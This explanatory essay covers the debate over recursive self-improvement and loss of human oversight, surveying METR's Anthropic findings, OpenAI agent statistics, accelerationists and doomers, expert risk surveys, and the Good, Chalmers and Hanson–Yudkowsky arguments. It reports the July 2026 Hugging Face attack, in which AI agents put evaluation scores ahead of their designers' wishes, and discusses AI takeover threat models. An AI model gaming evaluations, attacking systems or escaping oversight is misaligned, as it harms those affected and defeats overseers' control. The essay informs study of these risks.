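# Techno-optimists, doomers and the question of whether self-improving AI could outrun human oversight

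## What is the disagreement about?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then helps to build AI that is better still. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and after that, he wrote, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, opens with this passage, which is still about the shortest statement of what people disagree about now.

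People who expect very capable AI soon disagree about whether it will be safe. *Doomer* is an often hostile label for someone who thinks that advanced AI built on the present course is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. A *techno-optimist* expects advanced AI to do far more good than harm and opposes slowing its development much. Much of their argument is about whether AI that builds AI could advance faster than people can understand or correct it.

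That argument became much more heated in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mother Jones, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic now runs very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

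Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They want a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown.

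Other commentators saw the same developments as ordinary technological compounding, with people using good tools to make better ones as they always have. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had already argued in September that no explosion was imminent, because AI could automate only short stretches of research and each further gain would require more computing power and money than the last. Mother Jones noted that figures OpenAI published on 18 November, using a measure similar to METR's, showed only a small increase in the company's rate of progress.

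### The basic terms

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable people at most cognitive work, but writers set different thresholds. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for instance, describes AGI as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which is a higher threshold than matching them. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it in almost the same way.

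There are milestones in between, and people often confuse them. A superhuman AI researcher could beat everyone at building AI while remaining mediocre at running a law firm. Lifland and colleagues use another term, "top-expert-dominating AI", for systems that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the two and expects the first to lead quickly to the second, since a company could use its artificial researchers to build everything else. A person can accept a 2027 date for automated research without accepting that prediction.

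*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train systems on what they can score, and a system can score well without doing what they wanted. Mother Jones gives the example of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents put doing well on an evaluation ahead of their designers' wishes.

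*Human oversight* is people's ability to see what AI systems do, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. Alignment and oversight can fail separately. With good oversight, people can catch a badly aligned system before it does much harm. A well-aligned system may be safe even if nobody can inspect it, but people would have no way to know that.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, but people use the term very inconsistently. After METR's report, Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might "no longer be in control of our future" within three to twelve months, which worried him a great deal. In the replies that Mowshowitz collected, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observed that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, like a gradual loss of influence. In the plain sense of the words,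 extinction would be a further step, and predicting it requires a further argument.

An *intelligence explosion* is AI self-improvement in which each gain makes the next one come sooner, so many years of progress fit into a short time. *Takeoff speed* is the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far above it. People who expect a "fast takeoff" (or "foom") think this could take months or less.

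A constant speed-up in research differs from an explosion, in which the speed-up itself keeps growing. If research settles at twice its old pace, every two years bring the progress that used to take four. In an explosion, AI doubles the pace, the better AI that results doubles it again, and this continues until something runs short. A single measurement of "about twice as fast" is consistent with either, which is one reason METR's finding could frighten some readers and leave others unmoved.

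### How developers make a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they gather an enormous amount of text, computer code and other data and train a neural network to predict what comes next in it. An algorithm adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, to improve the predictions. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers give the model tasks, such as programming problems with automatic tests, score its attempts, and shift the weights towards whatever earned high scores. In *evaluation*, staff and outside testers examine what the model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. *Release* involves deciding who gets access and running the model for customers, which requires a lot of additional software. Throughout the process, researchers come up with ideas,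 try them on small models, and apply whatever seems to work to the large one.

AI now helps with nearly all of this, but very unevenly. In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its *coding agents*, AI systems that work through a task step by step on a computer, complete assignments without human help. They complete 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write the software that runs a finished model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader kinds of work, including 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These numbers cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure what share of all research the agents could do.

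OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). One researcher said they had come up with the main idea themselves, but that it only started to work well once Codex suggested a modification. For both models, the people who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited humans with all the ideas they named.

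Some of the remaining jobs involve little computing. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. Someone also has to be in charge, and OpenAI said in an earlier report, from September, that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

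### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, has proposed the terms *weak recursion*, for AI used in research that people direct, and *strong recursion*, for AI that plans and builds its successor by itself.

An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works for Anthropic, is an example of weak recursion. He had built Nanochat, a small chatbot about as capable as a model OpenAI made in 2019, and had spent some months cutting its training time to just over two hours. In March 2026 he assigned an AI agent called Autoresearch to cut it further. Two days later training took one hour and 48 minutes, and after five more days it took one hour and 39 minutes. "I didn't touch anything," Karpathy said, in an account published by Hindustan Times. The changes were ordinary, such as better starting values for the training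 run, but he had missed them.

An AI agent worked for a week without human help and found a faster way to train a toy chatbot. This was still weak recursion, because Karpathy had picked the model and the goal, and the chatbot could not take over the research from the agent.

Nobody has demonstrated strong recursion. In an imagined example, a company tells its best model to produce a successor. The model chooses the research ideas, finds the data, launches the training runs, tests the result, decides that it is good enough, and gives the new model the same instruction. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares this to a line of descendants. He points out that something has to define "better", and that people may leave each new AI to refine that definition. After a few generations,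 the models might be quite different from the earlier ones.

Because people use "self-improvement" in both senses, the claim that it has begun can be true in one sense and false in the other. Anthropic's definition, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, is the strong one and requires an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". OpenAI's November report uses the term in the weak sense. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin seems to have used it in the weak sense too when he said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). According to a second-hand account in the personal blog post *2027*, he then explained that researchers and models were creating the next models together.

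METR's findings about Anthropic also describe weak recursion, at least so far. In a statement, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised them as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Weak recursion could still be harmful, and it could speed up progress a lot. The border between weak and strong recursion is also blurry, since people can hand over research a little at a time, and Mowshowitz is surely right that no particular moment will mark the start of self-improvement. If someone gradually stretched Karpathy's week to a year, replaced the toy chatbot with a frontier model and let the agent pick the goals, weak recursion would become strong at some point along the way.

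### Four separate questions

Underneath the labels, people are disagreeing about four things:

- Will AI come to do AI research by itself?
- If it does, will progress run away?
- Can people keep control of the AI that results?
- Is slowing down worth what it costs?

The answers are less closely linked than the two camps suggest. For example, a company might automate all of its research and still make only steady progress, because each new discovery takes more effort than the last. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith explains that the outcome depends on whether AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than those ideas become scarce.

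Whether people can keep control of AI also depends on more than speed. A slow takeoff gives them more time to notice that something is wrong, but they still have to notice it and be able to act. In a fast takeoff, people might still keep control if AI can do safety research as quickly as it does everything else. That possibility is part of OpenAI's stated reason for wanting an automated researcher. Whether to slow down is partly a question of fact (would it work, and would rivals slow down too?) and partly one of values, because someone has to weigh the harm of delaying AI's benefits against a danger of unknown size.

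Many people are hopeful about one of these questions and gloomy about another. Smith is hard to place in either camp. He thinks that even without an explosion, the present steady rate of progress will make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. He doubts that alignment research could make an explosion safe, so he is as pessimistic as the doomers about control. Yet he sees little point in slowing down to avoid one. He roughly estimates that halving the pace would delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he doesn't believe anyone could bring about a complete halt.

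Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than Lifland and colleagues do, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. But he favors much the same policy. He wants more time because he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it came that soon.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel combines views that many readers would expect to find in opposite camps. He expects superintelligence by 2030, but he has also spent a year and a half arguing that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

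Zittrain thinks that anyone with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something". He suspects there might be ways to reverse course even after self-improvement has taken hold, but he doubts that people would agree to use them, given how much cheap superintelligence would offer.

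## Who are the techno-optimists and the doomers, and what do they believe?

Many people call themselves techno-optimists, but hardly anyone calls themselves a doomer. Neither label describes a single set of beliefs. Some optimists think AI will soon be far smarter than people, and welcome it. Others think it will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did. Some of the people worried about AI want all work on superintelligence to stop, while others run the companies that are trying to build it.

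### Accelerationists

The best-known techno-optimist is probably Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the investment firm a16z. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that AI is computer code that people write, own and control, and that it is a category error to imagine it wanting to kill anyone. In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), a broader case for technology in general.

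He thinks economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could find cures for common causes of death. He therefore believes slowing AI down would cause deaths, which he describes as "a form of murder".

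That charge depends on the danger on the other side being small, and the manifesto contains almost no argument that it is. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, next to "sustainability" and "tech ethics", and declares that people will always be the masters of technology. The June essay does give a reason for thinking the danger is small. But Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" and wants to speed it up, so he is closer to the doomers than to most sceptics on whether progress could feed on itself.

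Andreessen says his philosophy is neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both counts in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen still seems to stand by his essay, since his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation about it, on January 1, 2026.

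The manifesto defines *accelerationism* as deliberately propelling technological development, but the word is older. Roger Zelazny used "Accelerationists" in a 1967 science-fiction novel for characters who want to share advanced technology with everyone. In 2010 the philosopher Benjamin Noys borrowed the word to criticize theorists who hoped to get beyond capitalism by pushing it further. The best-known proponent of accelerationism is Nick Land, a British philosopher who has written about technology and markets as a single runaway process. Andreessen credits him with the phrase "techno-capital machine".

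*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of research on the dangers of AI. One founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computer-chip company. The founders draw on thermodynamics to describe living things, economies and minds as increasingly good ways of capturing and using energy. They think it is futile or harmful for a central authority to try to hold that process back.

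They also wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological intelligence. Andreessen puts Beff Jezos first on his list of "patron saints", but he insists that the machines work for people. If AI replaced humanity, Andreessen's project would have failed, but e/acc's might not have.

### Optimists who want something slower or safer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with an essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has been enormously good for people, but he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. His alternative, *defensive acceleration* or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. Buterin's main reason is political. If attacking is easy, people may feel they have to choose between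 frequent disasters and an authority powerful enough to watch everyone, and he wants neither. He also treats AI as a special case, because a new kind of mind could displace humans as the most capable beings on Earth.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI is a special case. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without a scientific breakthrough, and that governments should mostly prepare to withstand accidents and misuse. They still consider AI important and capable of harm. They are optimistic about control but fairly sceptical of other dramatic claims about AI, so Andreessen's label "techno-optimist" doesn't fit them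 well.

### Those who expect the worst

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closest to what people usually mean by doomers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would pursue goals its makers never intended and kill everyone. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* notes that Yudkowsky declines to put a percentage on the risk.

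However, the book's title begins with "if", and Yudkowsky and Soares think people can survive by not building such a machine. They campaign for an international agreement to stop development. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance but thinks nobody can prevent it is in one sense more pessimistic than they are.

### Those who expect both great benefits and serious danger

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doesn't belong to just one camp. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. But in 2023 he also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He builds AI despite that risk mainly because he thinks somebody else will if he doesn't, and he would rather have safety-minded developers in the lead.

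Paul Christiano helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself, he said there was a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. He means that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would have as little chance as one person fighting the US military. He thinks the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way.

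Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the research on neural networks that made today's AI possible. Hinton worries that nobody knows what will happen if people make something cleverer than themselves, because they have never done it before. Bengio worries most about systems that act by themselves instead of only answering questions, International Business Times reports. He had thought such AI was decades or centuries away. Both men signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

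### Those who think language models are the wrong machine

Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award, considers extinction fears absurd. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start a company. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, because a system trained to predict text does not learn how the physical world works and cannot plan properly in it. He expects other methods to reach that level, and thinks engineers can build the necessary restraints into the resulting systems.

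The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but draws almost the opposite political conclusion. He thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols before they can reason reliably. He wants strict regulation because companies are deploying present systems even though they are unreliable, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

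Many researchers share their technical doubts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That survey predates the models of 2026, but when the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, 52% still said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 22% said that it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

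People inside the leading AI companies tend to view self-improving AI differently from people outside them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Company staff see unreleased models, but they may also be more inclined to believe in what they are building, so it is hard to know which group is right.

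### How the positions compare

The table shows where each position falls on the four questions that divide people. Where a writer has not addressed a question directly, the entry is an interpretation of their wider argument.

| Position | Will AI do AI research by itself? | Will progress run away? | Can people keep control? | Is slowing down worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists: Andreessen, Verdon | Probably, alongside people | Yes, and they welcome it | Andreessen: yes. Verdon: central control is the wrong aim | No |
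| Defensive acceleration: Buterin | Possibly | Possibly | Only with strong defences and people closely involved | As an emergency measure |
| Normal technology: Narayanan, Kapoor | In part | No | Yes, with ordinary safeguards | No |
| Yudkowsky, Soares | Yes | Yes | Not with present methods | Yes, stop |
| Amodei | Yes | It will speed up, but how far is uncertain | Probably, with a real chance of failure | Yes, by pacing |
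| Christiano | Yes, soon | Quite likely, within a year or two | About even odds on the fastest path | Yes, probably now |
| Hinton, Bengio | Likely | Possibly | Nobody knows yet | Yes |
| LeCun | Not with language models | No | Yes, by design | No |
| Marcus | Not with language models alone | Not soon | Not reliably with today's systems | Yes, through strict regulation |

LeCun and Andreessen both oppose slowing down AI development, but LeCun thinks today's models are a dead end, while Andreessen expects a takeoff. If language models did begin to improve themselves quickly, Andreessen would have been right about the technology and LeCun wrong, but both would still have to answer the doomers' concerns about control.

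### Who uses the labels, and who has moved

In the 2000s, "doomer" was a name for people on internet forums who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation, and in 2018 it became a meme about a despairing young man. Critics of AI-safety campaigners adopted the word as the argument about chatbots grew louder in 2022 and 2023. Its meaning still varies. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, uses it for people who predict a catastrophic outcome. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) applies it to people who have long worried that AI agents might accidentally harm someone as they take on more responsibility, a definition that would include many ordinary engineers.

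Amodei rejects the label "doomer". In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said it made him very angry, because his father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later, and he understands the harm delay can do. Buterin opposes accelerating technology without steering it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that the choice is between utopia and catastrophe.

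According to Insider.gr, the doomers had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. That changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill everyone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff he was open to slowing down, and Amodei publicly called for the industry to do so.

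Some people who were already worried became much more worried. Christiano said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote in November that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". The tone has also changed at Meta, LeCun's former employer, though perhaps only because someone else now speaks for it. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Outlook India.

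Mother Jones reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds too, though others were reassured by OpenAI's modest figures. The magazine also notes that the AI safety world is small. Christiano, for instance, is married to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who has issued similar warnings. When several such people become alarmed in the same month, they may be reacting to the same evidence and to each other, so it would be a mistake to treat their warnings as independent.

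### What surveys of researchers show

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the newest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

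In one question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the previous edition, from 2023, the figures were 5% and 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

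So half of those who answered saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on this scale. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers are also almost two years old, and the respondents had not seen the Hugging Face attack or the models that carried it out.

Other people object to the question itself. After the 2023 edition, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about the survey's framing. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how unsure they are. Their own survey of AI researchers, which received 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024, asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 4% named alignment and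 control, 9% misinformation and 11% malicious use.

That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, though it seems to contradict them, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The AI Impacts respondents also worried more about misinformation: 83% found AI-assisted misinformation a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The open question is good for finding out what researchers have on their minds, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

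Researchers don't agree about speed either. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, apparently drawing on the same survey. The Cybernews survey had only 103 respondents, so it is weak evidence that researchers as a whole have changed their views.

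### Why the odds are hard to compare

People in the field call a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom", but they don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed an expert panel in May and June 2026 and defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Other people mean extinction, or a takeover that people might survive.

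| Whose estimate | What happens | By when | On what condition | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | All humans die | Within a decade | None stated | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Hinton | All humans die | Within a decade | None stated | 10% is "not unreasonable" | International Business Times |
| Christiano | AI takes over | No date for this figure | Fastest, easiest development | About 50% | Christiano |
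| AI Impacts respondents | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | None stated | Median 10% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | Slow AI progress | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Four of these six estimates are 10%, but they cover three different events. The panel's estimate for rapid progress falls to 1% if the deadline is 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a list that gives Hinton's estimate as 50%. This needn't conflict with the 10% estimate for a decade, since the 50% estimate has no such deadline.

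The same person can give several estimates that could each be quoted as their p(doom). In a 2023 blog post, Christiano gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover, a 20% probability of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% probability of humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in that time.

Who is asked matters at least as much as how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%, about ten times the median among researchers in 2023. The organisers had slightly adapted the AI Impacts question, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also notes that the audience had chosen to attend.

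The same caution applies to a series of interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released in 2026 by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, put the odds of extinction at about even, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put them at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, many of them on safety teams, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Selection can also make estimates more optimistic, because people who are hopeful about AI may be more likely to make it their career, a bias raised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

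All these figures are opinions, as Christiano says of his own, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. They do show that the person giving them takes the danger seriously, and a change in one person's answer to the same question can be informative, but the difference between one person's 10% and another's 20% probably isn't.

### What the public thinks

Wording affects polls of the public just as much. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A year later, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked about various risks, and only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Americans are unlikely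 to have become less worried, because the news had been far more alarming in between. The lower figure probably reflects the wording, since "high risk" is a stronger phrase than "somewhat likely".

In September 2026, the firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 55% to 65% of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but on average only 12% thought it almost certain. When asked to choose, 45% to 51% preferred to pause AI development, and 31% to 40% preferred to continue for the sake of large benefits.

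Support for going slower is more consistent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that month, 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. In an October poll by AP and NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said it was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

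It is less clear whether Americans want to stop AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded in September that people wanted to slow it without halting it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of likely voters favoured a bill described to them in a poll that month by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The bill would pause advanced AI until a regulator was in place and ban superintelligence permanently. Many people may see a pause until rules are written as a way of slowing down.

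## How could AI that improves AI lead to runaway progress?

Both the fear of runaway AI progress and the hope for it go back to an argument made more than sixty years ago. Researchers have since turned that argument into a fairly simple mathematical model, and much of the current disagreement is about one number in it.

### Good's argument

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and I. J. Good wrote in 1959 about a machine designing a better machine, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good's best-known version, from 1965, comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

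1. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines.
2. The machines it designed could design better ones still, and so on.
3. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

The first premise is true by definition, but the second needs an argument. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better than people at building machines, then it should be able to build something better than itself. That is enough to start the process, but it doesn't determine how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. If each improvement is smaller than the last, the total gain might be limited.

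Techno-optimists and doomers can both quote Good to support their views. Good (1965) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, though Gizmodo includes it. Good was right to expect that the first such machine would use a vast artificial neural network.

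### Chalmers's more careful version

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), divided the argument into stages so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

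1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion is much weaker than a forecast of superintelligence in 2030. Each premise also has an exception for *defeaters*, his term for things that stop people or machines from using an ability they have. A nuclear war would be a defeater. So would a successful international ban, which therefore would not refute the argument.

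For the first premise, Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, ought to manage it eventually. The second premise depends on whether the method used to build the first AI is easy to extend. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. A perfect copy of a human brain might be a dead end for the same reason. Machine learning is easier to extend because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

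The third premise, the intelligence explosion itself, depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought critics should focus their objections on this assumption. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than its creator, as in Good's argument, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above that of the first machine.

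Chalmers doubted that gains would shrink like this. He noted that the difference between Turing and an average person is small in some sense, yet Turing helped invent the computer while most people design nothing comparable. This is some evidence that a little extra ability can matter a great deal, but little evidence about whether the next improvement will be harder than the last. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes the argument at about this point, claiming that Chalmers and others rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

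An AI might use its programming skill to become an ever better programmer without gaining wisdom or any talent for making peace. Chalmers expected enough abilities to rise together to make an intelligence explosion interesting, though he considered this an open question. He thought the most serious obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would probably not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

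### Sudden and local, or gradual and spread out?

If AI does improve itself, one project might leave the rest of the world behind, or thousands of companies might advance more or less together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about which was more likely in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Those posts fill much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which many people contributed over decades as gears led to steam engines and steam engines led to railways. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve its own design so quickly that nobody else could catch up. They disagreed mainly about what intelligence consists of. If it is mostly a few deep insights, one team could find them and get far ahead,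 but progress would be slow if it is mostly a huge stock of knowledge and useful tricks, much of which others can copy.

So far Hanson has been right about how developers build more capable AI. Today's models needed enormous quantities of human writing and very expensive chips, neither of which a small team could have produced on its own. Several companies have models of similar ability. For some years AI has also helped researchers without replacing them, which gives people time to learn from systems that are useful but limited.

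Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about AI's generality and pace of progress. The same model can write software, translate a contract and attempt a mathematical proof, so developers did not have to build a separate one for each job. Progress from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first ChatGPT took three years, which was faster than any change in the Industrial Revolution.

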